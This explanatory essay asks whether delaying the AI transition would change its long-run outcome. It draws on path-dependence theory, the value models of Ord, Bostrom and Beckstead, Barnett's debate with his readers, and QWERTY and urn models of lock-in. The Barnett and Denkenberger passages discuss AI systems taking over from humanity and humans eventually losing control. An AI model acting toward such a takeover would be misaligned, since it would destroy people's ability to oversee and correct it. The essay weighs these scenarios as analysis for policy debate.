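# Path dependence and whether a delayed AI transition reaches the same destination

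## What it means for a delayed transition to reach the same destination

A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on the order and timing of earlier events. Economists use the idea to explain how a market can settle on one technology when it might have settled on another, and writers on the long-term future have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The question is whether delaying powerful AI by a year, or by ten, would change where the world ends up.

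A delay can change where someone ends up as well as when they arrive. If a train leaves an hour late and runs at its usual speed, its passengers still reach their scheduled station and lose only an hour. But another traveller, delayed by the same hour, might miss a connection, spend the night in a town she never meant to visit, find work there and settle. The lost hour hardly matters to her compared with what followed from it.

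The question is timely because in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, beginning with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Donald Trump responded the next day that he worried about losing America's lead to China, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

### The terms

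The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most intellectual work and reshapes the economy and the distribution of power. It may or may not reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them.

A delayed transition happens later than it otherwise would have, whether the cause is a law, a war, a chip shortage or a choice by the companies. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping development. Pacing is still a source of delay, because a company that works at half speed for two years finishes about a year late.

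The destination is the set of lasting features of the world after the transition: who holds power, which values and institutions prevail, and how well people live. Other things can still change once the world reaches it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of either the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence. In either case, the system of government might later change a great deal, but which country became dominant could still affect how the future goes over the very long run.

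David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, gives a stricter definition of path dependence than the one above. A process is path dependent if its history permanently affects its long-run behaviour. Some processes are not path dependent because they settle at a single point whatever happened on the way. Others never settle, but the odds of finding them in any given state eventually stop depending on where they started. Mathematicians call such random processes ergodic.

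David's illustration is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with fixed odds. It works like a board game in which a token moves by the throw of a die and one square is a trap it can never leave. Nobody can predict the route, but if every square leads to the trap sooner or later, the token ends there. If there is a second trap, the early throws matter because they decide which one the token falls into.

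Convergence means that different starting points, or interrupted paths, tend to lead to the same place, as on the board with one trap. Farming is a good historical candidate, unlike the phonetic alphabet, which appeared only once. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, notes that farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, and infers that whoever began it first probably only hastened something that would have happened anyway. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, because scholars still debate whether it would have happened at all if it had not started the way it did.

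David defines lock-in as entering a region from which a system cannot escape without some outside force or shock. One such shock, he says, was microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s and undermined the regulatory regime that had governed American telephones. The Forethought essay instead uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, there is notable uncertainty before lock-in about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real chance. This includes a case that David's definition leaves out, in which rulers could change course at any time but never will. It also makes lock-in a matter of degree.

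Hysteresis is an effect that persists after its cause has gone. In macroeconomics, Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2020) use the word in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* to mean that the level of a country's output depends on the history of shocks to it. They found that more than ten years after the global financial crisis began, output in the advanced economies was still clearly below its pre-crisis trend. Such an economy keeps growing from a lower level rather than getting stuck.

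### Three results of a delay

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve over time. Its height is the value of human life at each moment, which can be taken here as wellbeing, and the area under it is the total value. To picture the three possible results of a delay, suppose that without one the curve would rise gently for a few years, climb steeply during the AI transition and then level off on a high plateau.

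The mildest is a pure delay: the same course of events, reached later, with nothing else changed. The curve runs roughly flat for as long as the delay lasts and then makes the same climb to the same plateau, so that the whole picture has slid to the right. While one world is climbing and the other still waits, the gap between them is wide. Once both are on the plateau it has closed. Pure delay can still be very costly to the people who live through the wait; Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. (The reverse of a delay, reaching the later stages of the same course sooner, is a speed-up. Ord calls the one-off version an "advancement" and keeps "speed-up" for a lasting change of rate.)

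In a permanent level loss, growth returns to its old rate but the level stays permanently below where it would have been. The curve keeps its shape and timing but is lower, either by a fixed amount, which Ord calls a loss, or by a fixed proportion, which he calls a diminution. The evidence that this happens to real economies comes from recessions. The IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) reports that growth returns to its long-run rate after a recession, but without the fast rebound that economists long assumed would carry output back to its old trend. In a sample of 190 countries, it finds persistent output losses of 5 percent after balance-of-payments crises, 10 percent after banking crises and 15 percent after both together.

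The third result is a trajectory change, a lasting difference in where the course leads rather than when it gets there. On the graph, the curve may level off on a higher plateau or a much lower one, climb and then fall, or stop early because humanity has died out. Some trajectory changes would hardly show on the graph, since two worlds can be equally comfortable on average while very different people hold power in them. Ord accepts a limit of this kind. He says his framework does not cover parts of morality that are unrelated to value, and mentions personal freedoms as a possible example.

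A pure delay is hard to tell from a level loss. If an economy growing at 2 percent a year permanently loses 10 percent of its output, it falls a little over five years behind schedule and stays that far behind for as long as the growth continues. Both descriptions fit these figures. They differ only when growth slows, because a delayed curve catches up with the original at the plateau, while a lowered one never does. So if a pause in AI development left the world poorer than it would have been for twenty years afterwards, that alone wouldn't show whether the pause had caused a delay or a level loss.

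An economy can also make up lost time. Milton Friedman, whom Cerra and colleagues quote, compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board. A recession plucks the string downwards and it springs back to the board, and the harder the pluck, the longer the return. If the AI transition behaved like that, starting late would not delay its completion.

### How timing could alter the outcome

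There are at least four ways in which the timing of the transition could change where it leads:

- Increasing returns mean that the more people adopt a thing, the more attractive it becomes to the next adopter, which is why, as the economic-history article *Path Dependence* explains, new railways have nearly always copied the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured a different one.
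- Technological lock-in keeps an early design in place after its original advantages have gone, because each new piece of equipment has to work with what is already there.
- A change in who leads can follow when one company or country slows down and its rivals do not, so that the transition takes place under different leaders with different aims.
- Institutions can outlast their cause, partly because, as David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, argues, past experience gives people matching expectations of one another and lets them coordinate without central direction.

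Any of these can make the outcome better or worse. Increasing returns would spread a safe way of building AI as readily as a dangerous one, and a delay might give the better design time to gain an early following or the worse one time to become entrenched. The lead might pass to someone more or less careful. An inspection body set up in a panic could still be useful thirty years later, and a ban could still be holding back medicines long after the hazard had passed. David makes the general point that lock-in can leave a system in the best available state, in one just as good as the alternatives, or in one that everybody would wish to have avoided.

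Some early choices in AI may already be of this kind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to the split between developers who publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and those who keep them private and sell access. Each practice brings its own patterns of control and adoption. The paper treats this as path dependence already under way, but the split is only a few years old, so it is weak evidence about what will last.

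### The date and the conditions

If the token on the board with two traps is held still for ten turns before play resumes, the wait does not change the odds, even though the process is path dependent. The die may fall differently than it would have without the wait, but nobody could predict how, so this gives no one a reason to want or fear the wait. The wait can have a foreseeable effect only if something about the board changes during those ten turns.

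A delay can change where the AI transition ends up only by changing the conditions under which it happens, such as who leads the frontier, how well researchers understand the systems they build, how many chips exist and who owns them, what the law requires, and who is in government. Whether a delayed transition reaches the same destination therefore depends on which conditions change during the delay and whether those changes affect the outcome.

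Any actual delay changes more than the date, because elections still take place and chip factories keep running in the meantime. Pure delay, in which only the date changes, is best treated as a baseline. Anyone who thinks a delay would make the outcome better or worse than this baseline then has to name the condition that would be different.

Christiano (2013) argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* that speeding everything up changes how soon humanity arrives without changing where it is going. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, suggests advancing certain kinds of progress relative to others as a way of "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". The same reasoning applies to slowing down. Delaying AI capabilities, safety research and lawmaking by a year each would be close to a pure delay, but delaying only capabilities would not, because the other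 two would advance relative to them.

The two sides of the September 2026 dispute focus on different conditions that a slowdown could change. Amodei writes that the question for any slowdown was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and his answer is alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. He thinks an extra year or two of it, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He expects the research to change how well people understand and control the systems. Trump's objection is about who is in front. Neither man is describing a pure delay. Both conditions could change at once, and the argument would then be about how much each would change and how much each matters.

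All this assumes that conditions at the time of the transition have lasting effects. That is open to doubt, because civilisation has always been changing, and the effects of any single event, even this one, might fade. The Forethought essay responds that a period of change can still end in a stable state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Its more substantial argument is that AI could remove the causes of much of this past change. Rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after them. A dominant power with advanced AI might train a system to enforce a constitution, store copies of that system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted from it.

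MacAskill is not confident that events like this will happen, but he expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes differ in worth) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, the conditions in place when the transition comes could matter for a very long time. If things instead keep changing as they have before, transitions in 2030 and 2040 would probably lead to much the same place, and the main difference would be the ten-year delay.

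## How to value a delay: later arrival against a different outcome

Anyone deciding whether to delay the AI transition has to weigh what would be lost by arriving late against the chance that waiting makes the eventual outcome better or worse. Philosophers developed a way to compare the two well before the current dispute about AI, starting with the settlement of space.

### Speed and safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom began by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each, or 10²³ people in total. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds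 instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

On those figures, bringing technology forward by one second would do more good than almost anything else a person could attempt. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. If a civilisation could survive for a billion years, then one extra percentage point on its chance of getting started is worth 1 percent of a billion years, which is 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is that cutting existential risk by one point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.)

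This holds for someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever enjoys it. Bostrom gives a different answer for "person-affecting" views, on which the people who matter are mainly those who exist now or will come to exist, and the further lives that extinction would prevent are not part of its harm. On these views, extinction would be bad because it would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, a harm in the same range as poverty and disease. But if medicine might advance fast enough to keep some of those people alive until the benefits arrive, they also have a strong reason to want speed, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this tradeoff in a 2026 paper on timing.

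Nicholas Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) distinguishes speeding up development from changing its trajectory. Beckstead argues that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly made it arrive sooner. The United States Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to alter.

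He too finds that speeding up progress matters less than reducing the risk of extinction. He gives humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected future is therefore at least 10 billion years long. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, while people could probably speed up progress by a few decades at most.

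Beckstead also made two corrections that matter for delay. First, things other than avoiding extinction can change a trajectory. A slight but lasting improvement in people's values, for example, could make the whole future a little better. Second, changing the speed of development can change the risk of extinction. He supposes a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1 percent chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that such a war kills everyone. If humanity got through the dangerous century in 99 years and so ran 1 percent less risk, the year saved would add 100 expected years. The figures are illustrative, and Beckstead allows that someone else's calculation might point the other way, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. If he is right, a year's delay probably matters mainly because it changes the risk, and the lost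 year itself matters little.

### Ord's four changes

Ord turned these comparisons into formulas. He writes v(t) for the height of his curve at time t, measured in value per year, and T for the number of years from now until humanity's future ends. The total value is the area under the curve, which equals the average value per year, v̄, multiplied by T.

He then describes four idealised ways to alter the curve. An advancement moves it to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage d years sooner. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so that 101 years of progress takes 100 years and 1,010 years of progress takes 1,000. A gain raises the curve by the same amount in every year. Saving a species might do this, if its survival is worth the same every year. An enhancement raises the curve by a fixed proportion, as better values might if they guided everything afterwards.

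| Change | New curve | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years, end date fixed | v(t + d) | about (v(T) − v(0)) × d |
| Advancement by d years, end date moves with progress | v(t + d) | about −v(0) × d |
| Speed-up by a factor s, end date fixed | v(s × t) | about (v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T |
| Speed-up by a factor s, end date moves with progress | v(s × t) | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × T |
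| Gain of g a year | v(t) + g | g × T |
| Enhancement by a factor k | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × v̄ × T |

A delay is an advancement with a negative sign: put −1 for d and the formula gives the value of arriving a year late.

T, the length of the future, multiplies the value of every change except an advancement, even though an advancement permanently changes the date of every later stage. Ord notes that a longer future would make an advancement worth more if value kept growing exponentially until the very end, because the advancement would then raise the value of every later year by the same proportion, as an enhancement does. He doubts that such growth could continue over very long periods.

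Reducing extinction risk behaves like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 percent.

### Why the sign depends on how humanity ends

Ord values an advancement of one year by dividing the area under the curve into three parts. A is the first year of the original future, B is the rest, up to the original end date, and C is the year that would have followed if humanity had not ended then.

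Suppose something outside human control, such as the sun burning out, fixes the end date. The original future is worth A + B, where A is the value of the first year and B is the value of the rest. The advanced future skips A, runs through B a year early and has time for an extra year at the end, worth C, so its total value is B + C. The advancement is therefore worth C − A. Since A is roughly a year at today's value, v(0), and C is roughly a year at the final value, v(T), this is about v(T) − v(0). The advancement is good if life at the end is better than life now.

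Now suppose that progress itself causes extinction. In a 2024 essay, Ord gives the example of a powerful technology whose discovery inevitably leads to extinction soon afterwards. If everything happens a year sooner, so do the discovery and the extinction. The advanced future again skips A but ends before it reaches C, which leaves only B. Humanity loses a year at today's value and gains nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

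If the world's end date is fixed, a one-year delay adds a year of life as it is now and removes a year at the end, when life may be far better. If the end date moves back with the delay, the world gains the extra year and loses nothing. A pure delay is therefore bad in the first case and good in the second, provided that life today is worth living.

Ord does not say which case is more likely. The timing of an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption would not depend on progress, while nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy could depend on how far civilisation has progressed. He argues that historians can show in detail how progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it also brings forward the end. He insists that he is not arguing that progress is bad. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because they usually model progress as continuing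 for ever. In such models there is always another, better year to bring forward, which he finds uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, where each round of investors is paid with the next round's money.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly models a one-year pause in science at the start of a "time of perils", a period in which an event might destroy civilisation. Under the paper's assumptions, the pause postpones the danger by a year without making it easier to survive, and people must still get through it to reach the better period beyond. The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that the better period is worth the same whenever it begins.

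A one-year delay may have dangers of its own, because it would expose the world to another year of the risks it already faces. Conversely, Ord points out that advancing progress by a year could be good even if all the later dangers also came a year sooner, provided it skipped the risks of the year it cut out. He notes that an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives similar results.

### A worked example

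Suppose life is worth 1 unit a year now and the AI transition quickly raises it to 100 a year, where it stays until a fixed end date. A one-year delay replaces a year worth 100 with a year worth 1, a loss of 99 units. The loss is the same however long the future is, because the delayed world still reaches the same plateau. An outcome that is 1 percent better, by contrast, adds 1 unit in every year of the plateau.

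| Length of the future | Cost of a one-year delay | Worth of a 1% better outcome | Improvement that would repay the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99 | about 100 | about 1% |
| 10,000 years | 99 | about 10,000 | about 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 years | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

As a rule of thumb, a delay is worthwhile if the percentage by which it improves the outcome is larger than the percentage of the future it takes up. If the future lasts a century, waiting a year for a 1 percent better outcome gains about as much as it loses. If it lasts a million years, the same wait gains about ten thousand times what it loses. A ten-year delay would need to improve the outcome by about 10 percent over a century, or by about one part in 100,000 over a million years.

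The rule also applies when a delay makes the outcome worse. A pause that let a more careless developer take the lead and made the outcome 1 percent worse would lose the million units as well as the 99.

Two people could therefore agree on all of a pause's effects and still disagree about whether to have one, because one considers the next century and the other considers the next million years. Someone who counted only the next 40 years would value the 1 percent improvement at about 40 and reject the delay.

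Discounting, the practice of counting later value for less, has much the same effect as a short horizon. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a plateau of 100 units a year that never ended would be worth 5,000 today. A 1 percent improvement would add 50, while a year's delay still loses about 98, so the delay would have to improve the outcome by about 2 percent to be worthwhile. Ord refuses to discount value this way. Money may be worth less to later people because they are richer, but he sides with the moral philosophers who hold that people's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrives if it goes to someone else.

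Over a long future, how humanity ends matters less than it first seems. If the end date moves with progress, the one-year delay gains 1 unit instead of losing 99, but both figures are tiny beside the roughly 100 million units that the whole million-year future is worth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction during the year of waiting would therefore reduce expected value by about 100 units, about as much as the delay itself does if the end date is fixed.

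### Would the improvement have come anyway?

The million-unit gain depends on an improvement that lasts a million years and that nobody would have made later. Ord regards this as a serious challenge to many proposed improvements. If a change was going to happen anyway, whoever makes it now has only brought it forward, as the first farmers probably did. The same is true of most scientific discoveries, because someone else would usually have made them eventually.

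Suppose a one-year delay lets governments set up a good system for inspecting AI companies, which makes life 1 percent better. If they would have set up the same system ten years later without the delay, the improvement is worth 1 unit a year for ten years, so the world loses 99 units from the delay and gains 10.

The challenge does not apply to some changes. Ord mentions saving something irreplaceable from destruction and improving humanity's values before they become fixed. Preventing extinction is another, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Beckstead adds two reasons why a lesser mistake might also last. Later generations can usually fix a problem as well as we can, but they may not see it as a problem if their values have changed, and they may find an entrenched standard too expensive to replace. We can't use the formulas to determine whether anything like this would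 make an AI outcome last, because that depends on the machines and institutions involved.

### Where the formulas stop working

Ord's curve can represent a theory of value only if value can be at least roughly added up and each part of it can be assigned a time. Many theories meet both conditions, including some person-affecting ones. Two that don't are the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and the view that extra people count for less the more people there are across all of history. On either view, the value of a good century after the transition depends on how many people lived before it and how well they lived, so that century doesn't contribute a separate area under the curve.

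He also restricts the formulas to small changes. He thinks advancing everything by even one year would be very hard, and might take about a year's work from everyone alive. His estimate for area A assumes that value is changing slowly now. If it changes by less than 5 percent a year, the estimate for a one-year advancement is within 5 percent of the truth. An advancement that skipped part of a steep rise in value during the AI transition would break that assumption.

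Ord suggests treating value as flat during a delay, which makes the delay easier to value because an added year is worth the same as a year today. This assumption is plausible for a one-year delay but much less so for a decade, which is long enough for populations to age, wars to start and other technologies to mature. After such changes, the later part of the curve of value over time may no longer have the same shape.

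A pause in AI would also hold back only one part of civilisation, whereas Ord's advancement moves every part together. In the 2024 essay, Ord argues that if advancing everything at once turned out to be bad, but advancing some kinds of progress was good, then advancing the remaining kinds would probably be even worse than advancing everything. He calls this consequence uncomfortable and suggests that it might favour advancing moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying technological, economic and scientific progress. Anyone who argues for delaying AI on these grounds would still have to show that AI is one of the harmful kinds.

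### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that no one can know how a delay would affect the far future. Experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data, so he doesn't find claims about billions of years credible. He would rather rely on predictable effects, and he expects AI to speed up medical progress and greatly increase prosperity. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved.

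Barnett also thinks that Bostrom's argument does not carry over to AI. A large enough asteroid could leave nothing that might ever settle space. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread to other stars. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but would not remove all the value that Bostrom was counting.

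Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. His figure of nearly a billion deaths over ten years comes to just under 100 million a year, or a little over 1 percent of the people alive. Counting only those people, and treating every death alike, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than one percentage point. Barnett thinks it would achieve much less than that, because he considers the risk very low and believes that technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safe through widespread use rather than pauses. Someone who put the risk at 20 percent, and thought a year of research could cut it by a tenth, or two percentage points, could accept his method and favour the delay.

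Charlie Guthmann, one of several readers who replied to Barnett, argued that some things about the distant future are easier to predict than others. Someone who learned five million years ago that humans were going to evolve could not have foreseen many details, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. Guthmann also objected that Barnett can't claim not to know AI's harms while taking its benefits for granted. New drugs need at least seven years to win approval, so Guthmann would expect an AI capable of inventing them in 2030 to make little difference to patients until the early 2040s.

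The lag is Guthmann's weaker argument, since delaying the inventions by a year would still delay the cures by a year. His stronger argument is that medicine often lacks something other than inventions. People already know they should not smoke, and doctors often know when they are prescribing something useless. To the extent that this is true, AI would save fewer lives, so fewer people would die because of a delay.

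Another reader, writing as Denkenberger, argued that an AI takeover that replaced humanity would matter beyond people now alive unless the universe were almost exactly as valuable under AI control as under human control. Even a difference of one part in a billion would be enormous on Bostrom's scale. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover might only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, prevention gains them a period that is very short by astronomical standards. This reply applies Ord's contingency challenge to safety, which may not last.

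Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control in the end, but said that the stakes remain astronomical even if the probability is 99 percent, or 99.9999999 percent. This is a good reply at 99 percent, because a 1 percent chance of a lasting difference is still worth having. At the higher figure, a one-in-a-billion chance has to outweigh large and fairly predictable harms to the living. Beckstead admits that this sort of reasoning leads to trouble, because the simplest assumptions that support his own thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. He says he has no solution to this problem.

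Barnett's doubts weaken arguments that need an effect to last for a million years more than arguments about a single century, over which a 1 percent better outcome is enough to offset a year's delay. The century-scale argument for delay still needs evidence that early differences persist for decades, but economic and technological history can provide such evidence.

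## The typewriter keyboard and the song charts: how early chance can decide a contest

The layout of the typewriter keyboard has hardly changed since 1873, although the mechanical problem that produced it disappeared long ago. The economic historian Paul David made it the standard example of an early accident with lasting effects. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he argued that the layout beat a better one because of the order of events in the 1880s and 1890s. Critics have since discredited much of his evidence that the other layout was better, but the mechanism he described has held up, and it shows fairly exactly when a delay would change who wins.

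### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. By David's count, he was the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession. Because the bars hit the paper from underneath, she could not see the jam, and might lift the carriage to find the same letter printed repeatedly. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout. One of their changes moved the R to the top row, which let a salesman quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

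The machine cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon introduced machines with no typebars to jam. Some of these used a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

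David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. The typewriter and the typist's memory of its layout were now parts of one system and had to match, which David calls technical interrelatedness. The system also had economies of scale, because each QWERTY machine a firm bought made QWERTY training more useful, and each trained typist made QWERTY machines more useful. Finally, the investment in training was hard to reverse. By the 1890s manufacturers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, and few employers would pay for it when she might take the skill to another firm. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists.

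David concluded that competition had settled on "the wrong system". He considered the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932 better, and reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### An urn with a memory

David compared the typists' choices to draws from a Polya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one white. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. A short run might go like this:

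| Draw | Colour drawn | Red balls | White balls | Chance that the next is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Red | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Red | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | White | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | Red | 4 | 2 | 67% |

If the first ball had been white, the chance of red on the second draw would have been 33 percent instead of 67. By the time the urn holds 100 balls, adding one more changes the proportion of red by less than a percentage point. The proportion therefore settles down. From this start, every final proportion is equally likely, and the early draws have the most influence on which one results.

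The plain urn ends with a mixture of colours, whereas nearly every typewriter ended up with QWERTY. A single winner emerges only if a lead brings a more than proportional advantage. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour were proportional to the square of its number of balls. With two reds and one white, red would then have an 80 percent chance on the next draw, and eventually one colour would be drawn every time. David cites a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and two colleagues that in urns with increasing returns that never run out, one colour's share is certain to approach 100 percent, but nobody can tell beforehand which colour.

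### Arthur's two technologies

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled the same idea as a market. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to her at that moment and keeps it for good. Half, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. An outside observer knows everything about them except the order they will arrive in.

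Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. With some invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

| | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | 10 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 5 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S type | 5 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first everyone follows her own taste. A's lead over B rises by one when an R arrives and falls by one when an S arrives. Since the two are equally likely, the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If A gets three ahead, its extra users add 6 points to its worth, which outweighs the 5 points by which an S naturally prefers B. From then on the S types choose A too, and A's lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets three ahead. Arthur calls these two limits absorbing barriers. The walk is certain to reach one of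 them, after an average of nine adopters with these numbers.

The order of arrival alone can decide whether A or B wins. In a group of three Rs and three Ss, if the Rs come first, A goes three ahead and the Ss choose it too. If the Ss come first, all six people choose B.

Under constant returns, adoption doesn't change what a technology is worth. The Rs choose A and the Ss choose B, so each technology gets three adopters whatever order they arrive in, and over a long run the market splits evenly. Diminishing returns, where each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next, also lead to an even split. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives hydroelectric power as an example, because the best dam sites are used first. If each adopter took away 2 points instead of adding them, an R who found A three ahead would switch to B. The barriers would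 then push the walk back towards the middle, and a lead gained by early luck would soon disappear.

Arthur further concludes that under increasing returns the winner need not be the better technology, because each person considers only what the two are worth when she chooses. The winner also becomes harder to dislodge as its lead grows. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would bring the S types back to B when A has just gone three ahead, but it would take more than 35 points when A is twenty ahead. Arthur notes, however, that both technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

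### Eight versions of the same song chart

The typewriter contest happened only once, so nobody can check whether different early buyers would have changed the result. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), avoided this problem by running the same market many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

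One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used this group's downloads to measure quality, meaning how much these listeners liked a song without influence from others. They randomly assigned each of the other participants to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, and all the counts began at zero.

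In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than in the group without counts. The hits also differed from world to world. Some difference would arise by chance between any two groups of listeners, so the researchers measured how much by repeatedly splitting the group without counts in half at random. The worlds differed from one another more than those halves did. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and both the inequality between songs and the differences between worlds grew.

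Quality still limited what could happen. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank from one world to another. The best songs varied most in market share, so the same song could be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in another.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed new listeners false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not become real across the market as a whole.

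These experiments are good evidence that early chance can decide which songs become popular, since the worlds differed in nothing else. They are weaker evidence of lasting lock-in. A listener does not need her songs to be compatible with anyone else's, she loses nothing by changing her mind, and many songs can be popular at once. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where there is also advertising and press attention. Their design could not test whether stronger influence would make an early lead last for decades.

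### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) challenged David's evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found almost nothing to support the belief that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that the Navy's 1944 study retrained just fourteen typists, who needed 52 hours on average to recover their old speed. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, the flaws that Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out in the study included Dvorak's own apparent role in overseeing it.

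A later study by Earle Strong, for the US government's General Services Administration, included a fairer comparison. According to the article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong retrained one group on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, after 100 hours. He then gave them further practice while a second group, of equal ability, practised on QWERTY. The Dvorak group gained no advantage. Critics have accused Strong of bias too, in his case against Dvorak. More recently, in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both layouts and found Dvorak 4 percent faster.

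The 4 percent estimate is uncertain because it rests on only eight typists and on pairs of letters rather than sentences. If it is about right and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist would need about 2,500 hours of typing to make up the time. That is more than a year of full-time typing, compared with David's figure of ten days.

Five years after their first attack, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), turned to the theory. They divided path dependence into three degrees according to how much went wrong:

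- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects and nobody is worse off, as when someone parts his hair on the left for life because he happened to start that way.
- In the second, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have known at the time that it was wrong.
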